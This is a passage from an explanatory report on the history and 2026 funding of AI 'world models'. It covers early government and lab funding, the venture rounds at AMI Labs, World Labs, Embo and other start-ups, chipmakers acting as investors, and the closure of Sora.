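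There is even less evidence about motives. OpenAI and Runway gave a scientific justification for their language, saying that predicting video well requires some knowledge of how the world works. The suggestion that they chose the words for prestige is an inference from timing and from what the announcements left out. LeCun told a podcast in 2026 that "world model is quickly becoming a buzzword", according to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), but the term's popularity doesn't establish why anyone adopted it. Palazzolo and Hornstein, in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*, write that more founders are trying to attract investors' interest in these models. Those start-ups came after the term was already popular, so their behavior can't explain why Runway and OpenAI adopted the language.

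It is fair to say that the term "world model" widened when researchers added actions as inputs to video models and agents began to practise in them. For the text-to-video models of 2023 and 2024, it is more accurate to say that the name moved, because those models predicted in the same way as some of the older systems but weren't used for the same purpose.

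## Who paid for world models, before and after

Government agencies, universities and company laboratories paid for world models long before founders pitched them to investors. At least two US government agencies, the Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA, paid for work on the robot Shakey. NASA's contract ran from October 1970 to October 1971. Its final report, *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence* by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, describes how the group replaced the robot's computer and rewrote its software but hardly changed its body. The world model for the next experiments had 170 statements about seven rooms, counting the hallway and a "mystery room" with unknown contents.

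Later researchers mostly worked on these models as part of their jobs. Sutton developed Dyna at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company. Schmidhuber wrote the 1990 papers at the Technical University of Munich. Deisenroth was at the University of Washington and Rasmussen at Cambridge when they published PILCO. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer, spent ten years at Google DeepMind, according to the Chinese technology news report *英伟达投了！华人科学家造具身大脑，融资8亿元* (刘, 2026).

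Research papers name employers and sometimes grants but rarely budgets, so there is no total for this earlier spending to compare with later figures. Ha and Schmidhuber's networks and PlaNet could each be trained on a single graphics processor, which suggests the spending was modest.

### The rounds of 2026

Two world-model companies each raised about a billion dollars from venture investors in early 2026. Such investors buy part of a company and usually profit only if someone later pays more for it. LeCun's AMI Labs raised its billion in its seed round, a start-up's first substantial outside funding. Sacra's *AMI Labs* puts the company's value at about $4.5 billion including the new money, so investors bought about 23% of it. World Labs raised its billion from AMD, NVIDIA, the design-software company Autodesk and others, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD.

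In September, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in AMD stock (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). AMD expected to close the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved.

The other rounds were smaller. Odyssey's $310 million came from Natural Capital, Amazon, AMD's venture arm and Google's GV, among others (Dotson, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, 2026). The carmaker Chery was reportedly leading a round for Psibot, a Shanghai robotics company (Dina, *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*, 2026). Reactor, which sells software and cloud computing for running other companies' world models, added NVIDIA's venture arm as an investor in October (Shao, *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models*, 2026). In November, Embo (2026) announced a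 seed round to build a "brain" for robots.

Emulate's founders include Jack Parker-Holder and Philip Ball, who worked on Genie at DeepMind. About a month after its founding, the company was in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million, though the terms could still change (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). The Financial Times and Bloomberg gave different figures for the company's value before the investment.

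| Company | Reported in 2026 | Amount | Value of the company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | 10 March | $1.03 billion | About $4.5 billion | Sacra |
| World Labs | 2 April | $1 billion | Not given | Latham & Watkins |
| Odyssey | 17 June | $310 million | $1.45 billion | Dotson |
| Psibot | 23 July | Nearly $100 million, not yet final; about $300 million with earlier rounds | $1.48 billion | Dina |
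| Emulate | 17 September | Up to $700 million, in talks | $3 billion or $3.7 billion before the new money | Dina |
| Reactor | 5 October | $74 million over all rounds | Not given | Shao |
| Embo | 23 November | $110 million | Not given | Embo |

The table doesn't cover everything these companies have raised. AMD had invested in an earlier round at World Labs, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, so World Labs has probably raised more than the "roughly $1 billion" that Oreskovic gives. The table omits Runway because the company also sells video-editing and video-generation tools, and outsiders can't tell how much of its funding pays for world models.

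Any total for "world models" depends on which companies are included. Each row below adds to the one before it:

| What the count includes | Running total |
|---|---|
| Embo, which plans to have robots practise inside its model | $0.11 billion |
| AMI Labs and Odyssey, which also aim to predict how the world changes | $1.45 billion |
| World Labs' 2026 round, for a company whose first product makes 3D scenes | $2.45 billion |
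| Reactor, which runs other companies' models | $2.52 billion |
| Psibot's total, including the round that was not yet final | $2.82 billion |
| Emulate, if it raises the full amount | $3.52 billion |
| AMD's purchase of World Labs | $11.72 billion |

The total funding counted for world models can therefore differ by a billion dollars depending on which company's definition is used. Hawke of Odyssey, for example, classes World Labs as a spatial intelligence company and would leave it out.

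The last total is more than three times the one before because it includes AMD's purchase of World Labs, which makes it a poor measure of research spending. AMD is paying World Labs' shareholders in shares, and adding the price to World Labs' own round counts some of the same value twice. The fourth row best shows what these start-ups had raised in completed rounds, and AMI Labs and World Labs account for 80% of that total. None of the totals includes what Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI spend on world models internally, which may well exceed the start-ups' combined spending.

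### Investors who also sell the chips

Some of the largest backers sell the computing power that the start-ups need. NVIDIA invested in AMI Labs, World Labs, Reactor and Embo, and AMD invested in World Labs and Odyssey. Amazon also invested in Odyssey, which at the same time named Amazon's cloud business its preferred provider and gained access to Amazon's Trainium chips. Some of the money may therefore return to the investors as sales.

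A chip company can benefit from such an investment even if the start-up fails, because it learns what hardware the new models need and may win customers for that hardware. Li said that, before the sale, World Labs and AMD had worked together for about a year to train and run models on AMD's processors. Oreskovic writes that owning World Labs will help AMD design chips for new uses of AI. So a chipmaker's investment shows that it expects demand for computing, but is weaker evidence that it expects a particular robot to work.

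Governments are still involved in the field. Odyssey's backers include IQT, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, and Temasek, which Singapore's government owns, invested in AMI Labs' funding round. Unlike NASA, which received a report for its money in 1971, these investors hold shares in the companies they fund.

### What the money is for

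Computing is a large expense even after training ends. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, has said that each person using the Odyssey 2 model through the company's programming interface takes up a whole NVIDIA H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000 (Goldman, 2026, *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*). At that price, the chips to serve 1,000 people at once would cost $40 million, and Odyssey's entire $310 million would buy 7,750 chips. Renting chips spreads the cost but doesn't remove it. Reactor's business is to make such models cheaper to run.

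Good video data is also expensive to collect and label. Niantic Spatial, which grew out of the company that made Pokémon Go, has more than 30 billion images and 3D scans, mostly from players. Worldmodeldata, a start-up in Cambridge, raised £7 million in July 2026 to turn licensed video-game data into training sets (Dina, *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games*, 2026). Game data is attractive because a game can record the player's actions exactly, as in Dreamer 4's Minecraft recordings.

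Investors had earlier hoped that world models would be cheap. In *World Models and the Sparks of Little Robotics*, Bowman-Davis (2024), an engineer at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that they would help small robotics companies compete with large ones. If a self-driving car runs a red light, engineers at a big company can rebuild the scene by hand in a simulator, but a small company may not have enough staff to do this. With a world model, the small company could feed in the last few seconds of video before the mistake and test what would have happened if the car had acted differently. It could also simulate rain in Las Vegas using a model that had learned what rain looks like in Seattle or London.

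Bowman-Davis named reinforcement learning inside a learned model as a third use, citing *World Models* and Dreamer. At the time, GAIA-1 and similar systems used far less data and computing than the largest language models, and a small company could adapt a video model that someone else had trained. Less than two years later, a16z led the round for Embo, which plans to train its own model from scratch on internet video. The argument for the technology may still hold, since small companies can still adapt models such as Cosmos, but a16z was now also paying for the expensive work of training one.

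Several investors expected world models to make money in creative work before robotics. a16z's *Investing in World Labs* listed design, games, visual effects and virtual reality as immediate uses of World Labs' models and robotics as a longer-term one. AMD also described creative work as a current use and simulation for robots as a later one. Reactor says it already has projects with Hollywood studios, advertising platforms and streaming services, although it sees robots as a major area of focus. Cameron has also mentioned games, education, health care and defence.

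*The missing piece in robotics* (2026), an essay by another venture firm, SignalFire, contrasts software that writes working code with robots that still struggle to fold laundry or load a dishwasher. The missing piece, according to the rest of the title, is "A model of the world".

The people raising and spending the money often compare robotics to the history of language models, but they disagree about how far along robotics is. Psibot's founder, Viktor Wang, expects a "GPT-2 moment" in about two years, meaning a crude system that makes the potential obvious. Cameron wants to bring world models to their "GPT-3 moment". Ming-Yu Liu of NVIDIA told Goldman that a "ChatGPT moment" is near. All three have an interest in the comparison, because investors who missed the early language-model companies may not want to miss the next ones. Their statements are good evidence of what they believed, or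 wanted others to believe, but they don't measure what the models can do.

### Embo and the Dreamer line

Hafner founded Embo in San Francisco in April 2026 to build robot "brains" that learn partly from internet video, an approach the 2023 Dreamer preprint had suggested for future agents. Embo's chief technology officer, Wilson Yan, worked on Dreamer 4 with Hafner and had earlier created VideoGPT, a video generator.

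Embo's plan has three stages:

1. A single model learns from huge amounts of internet video by predicting it, which should teach it how objects behave and how tasks unfold.
2. The company trains the model further on the experience of its own humanoid robots.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the model's behaviour, with practice in imagined situations.

The plan combines Dyna's simulated practice with the kind of training that produced Sora. Dreamer 4 had already combined recordings with practice, but only in Minecraft. Embo is betting that the combination will also work when the video shows human hands in millions of kitchens and workshops, even though the robot's hands are different.

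Embo raised a $110 million seed round from a16z, Khosla Ventures, DST Global, NVIDIA and others. The announcement contains no test results, but describes the team's record, which includes Dreamer and work on systems that train models across 70,000 graphics processors. At the top price of an H200, that many processors would cost $2.8 billion, about 25 times what Embo raised. The round can pay for staff, robots and a first model, but training on 70,000 processors would probably take far more money or a partner with its own data centres.

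According to 刘, LeCun congratulated Embo on its robot world models, even though the company intends them to learn by predicting video. On this occasion, a shared purpose apparently mattered more to LeCun, too, than the disagreement over predicting pixels.

### Sora closes

A well-known video model can fail as a product, as Sora did. In early 2024, the filmmaker Tyler Perry paused an $800 million studio expansion after seeing a demonstration of it (EMARKETER, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*). OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024, then released Sora 2 in September 2025 with an app that let people put themselves into short videos.

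Disney agreed that December to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The deal was in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, and included no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and Disney withdrew from the deal. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI said the service that let other companies' programs use the model would close on 24 September (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

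OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, blamed "a lack of compute" in a CNBC interview quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. According to the article, weak demand was probably the deciding factor, because the app had fallen sharply in the charts after a popular launch. The article also mentions copyright disputes, OpenAI's turn towards business customers, and better and cheaper Chinese video models. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal account, gives a reason similar to Friar's, that OpenAI wanted the resources for more profitable work.

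These explanations are compatible. A product can survive high computing costs if many people pay for it, or low demand if it costs little to run, but Sora apparently had both high costs and falling interest. Google and others continued to develop their own video generators, so Sora's closure doesn't show that nobody will pay for generated video.

The research continued with the older goal of advancing robotics. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026) that Sora's researchers would work on "world simulation research to advance robotics". According to The Decoder, an internal memo set the goal of "automating the physical economy". OpenAI gave up the creative product, which investors in World Labs had expected to make money first, and kept the robotics research, which they had expected to make money later.

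In September 2026, Sora's former head, Bill Peebles, was planning a company with the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg to train video models for filmmakers (界面, *Jeffrey Katzenberg与前Sora负责人计划创办AI视频初创公司*, 2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was considering bringing Sora back. In November, OpenAI broke up its robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups, while its general-purpose models were beginning to run robots (Shao, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026). The move suggests that OpenAI no longer saw robotics as a job for a separate team, though it doesn't mean the company stopped working on world simulation. Embo's investors, by contrast, are funding a company that works only on robotics.

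### Did the name bring in the money?

The name "world model" may have helped companies raise money, since the largest funding rounds came after it had become fashionable. Palazzolo and Hornstein list Dream Labs among the new world-model companies, although its founder, a former NVIDIA researcher, had not yet said publicly what the company would do.

The business press also links the new companies to the older research. Goldman traces many of the current efforts to Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper and quotes Ha on agents that practise in "hallucinated dreams". The article covers Li's 3D scenes, LeCun's abstract predictions and a company whose real-time video lets shoppers try on clothes, but the paper's Doom experiment directly supports only models that an agent can practise in.

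But similar companies raised similar sums without relying on the name:

| Company | First round | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | World models, from Yann LeCun |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | A new AI laboratory, from David Silver |
| Embo | $110 million, November 2026 | A world model for robots |
| Genesis AI | $105 million, 2025 | A general-purpose model for robots |

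Silver helped to create AlphaZero and MuZero at DeepMind. Dina, who reports the sum, groups the Ineffable round with those of other researchers who left leading laboratories. It came only a month after AMI Labs' round, so the state of the AI market can't explain much of the small difference in valuation, which was slightly higher for Ineffable. A famous founder seems to have been enough to raise a round of this size.

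Interest in robots could also explain Embo's round. OODA Loop's *Genesis AI launches with $105M seed funding from Eclipse, Khosla* describes a company that wants to automate repetitive tasks, from laboratory work to housekeeping. Khosla Ventures backed both Genesis AI and Embo. a16z, which led Embo's round, has also supported robotics for quite different reasons. Its *Investing in Mind Robotics* stresses the combination of intelligence, hardware and deployment in factories.

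Better-known founders also generally raised more. Li and LeCun, who were famous long before they founded companies, each raised about a billion dollars. Cameron and Hawke came from self-driving cars and already had a working product, but their company, Odyssey, raised less than a third as much. Emulate's round is harder to explain by fame, because its founders were little known outside the field. They had worked on Genie, though, and investors may have been paying for that experience.

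Two pairs of companies can't settle the question. They were not chosen at random, and start-ups that called their products world models and failed to raise money rarely make the news. A better test would compare many robotics and video companies of similar age, with and without the name, including those that failed to raise money. Until someone does that, the most likely answer is that AMI Labs, World Labs and Embo could have raised large sums under another name.

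The name probably matters more to companies such as Reactor and Worldmodeldata. They sell computing and data to world model developers, so their investors have to believe there will be enough of those developers to make a market.
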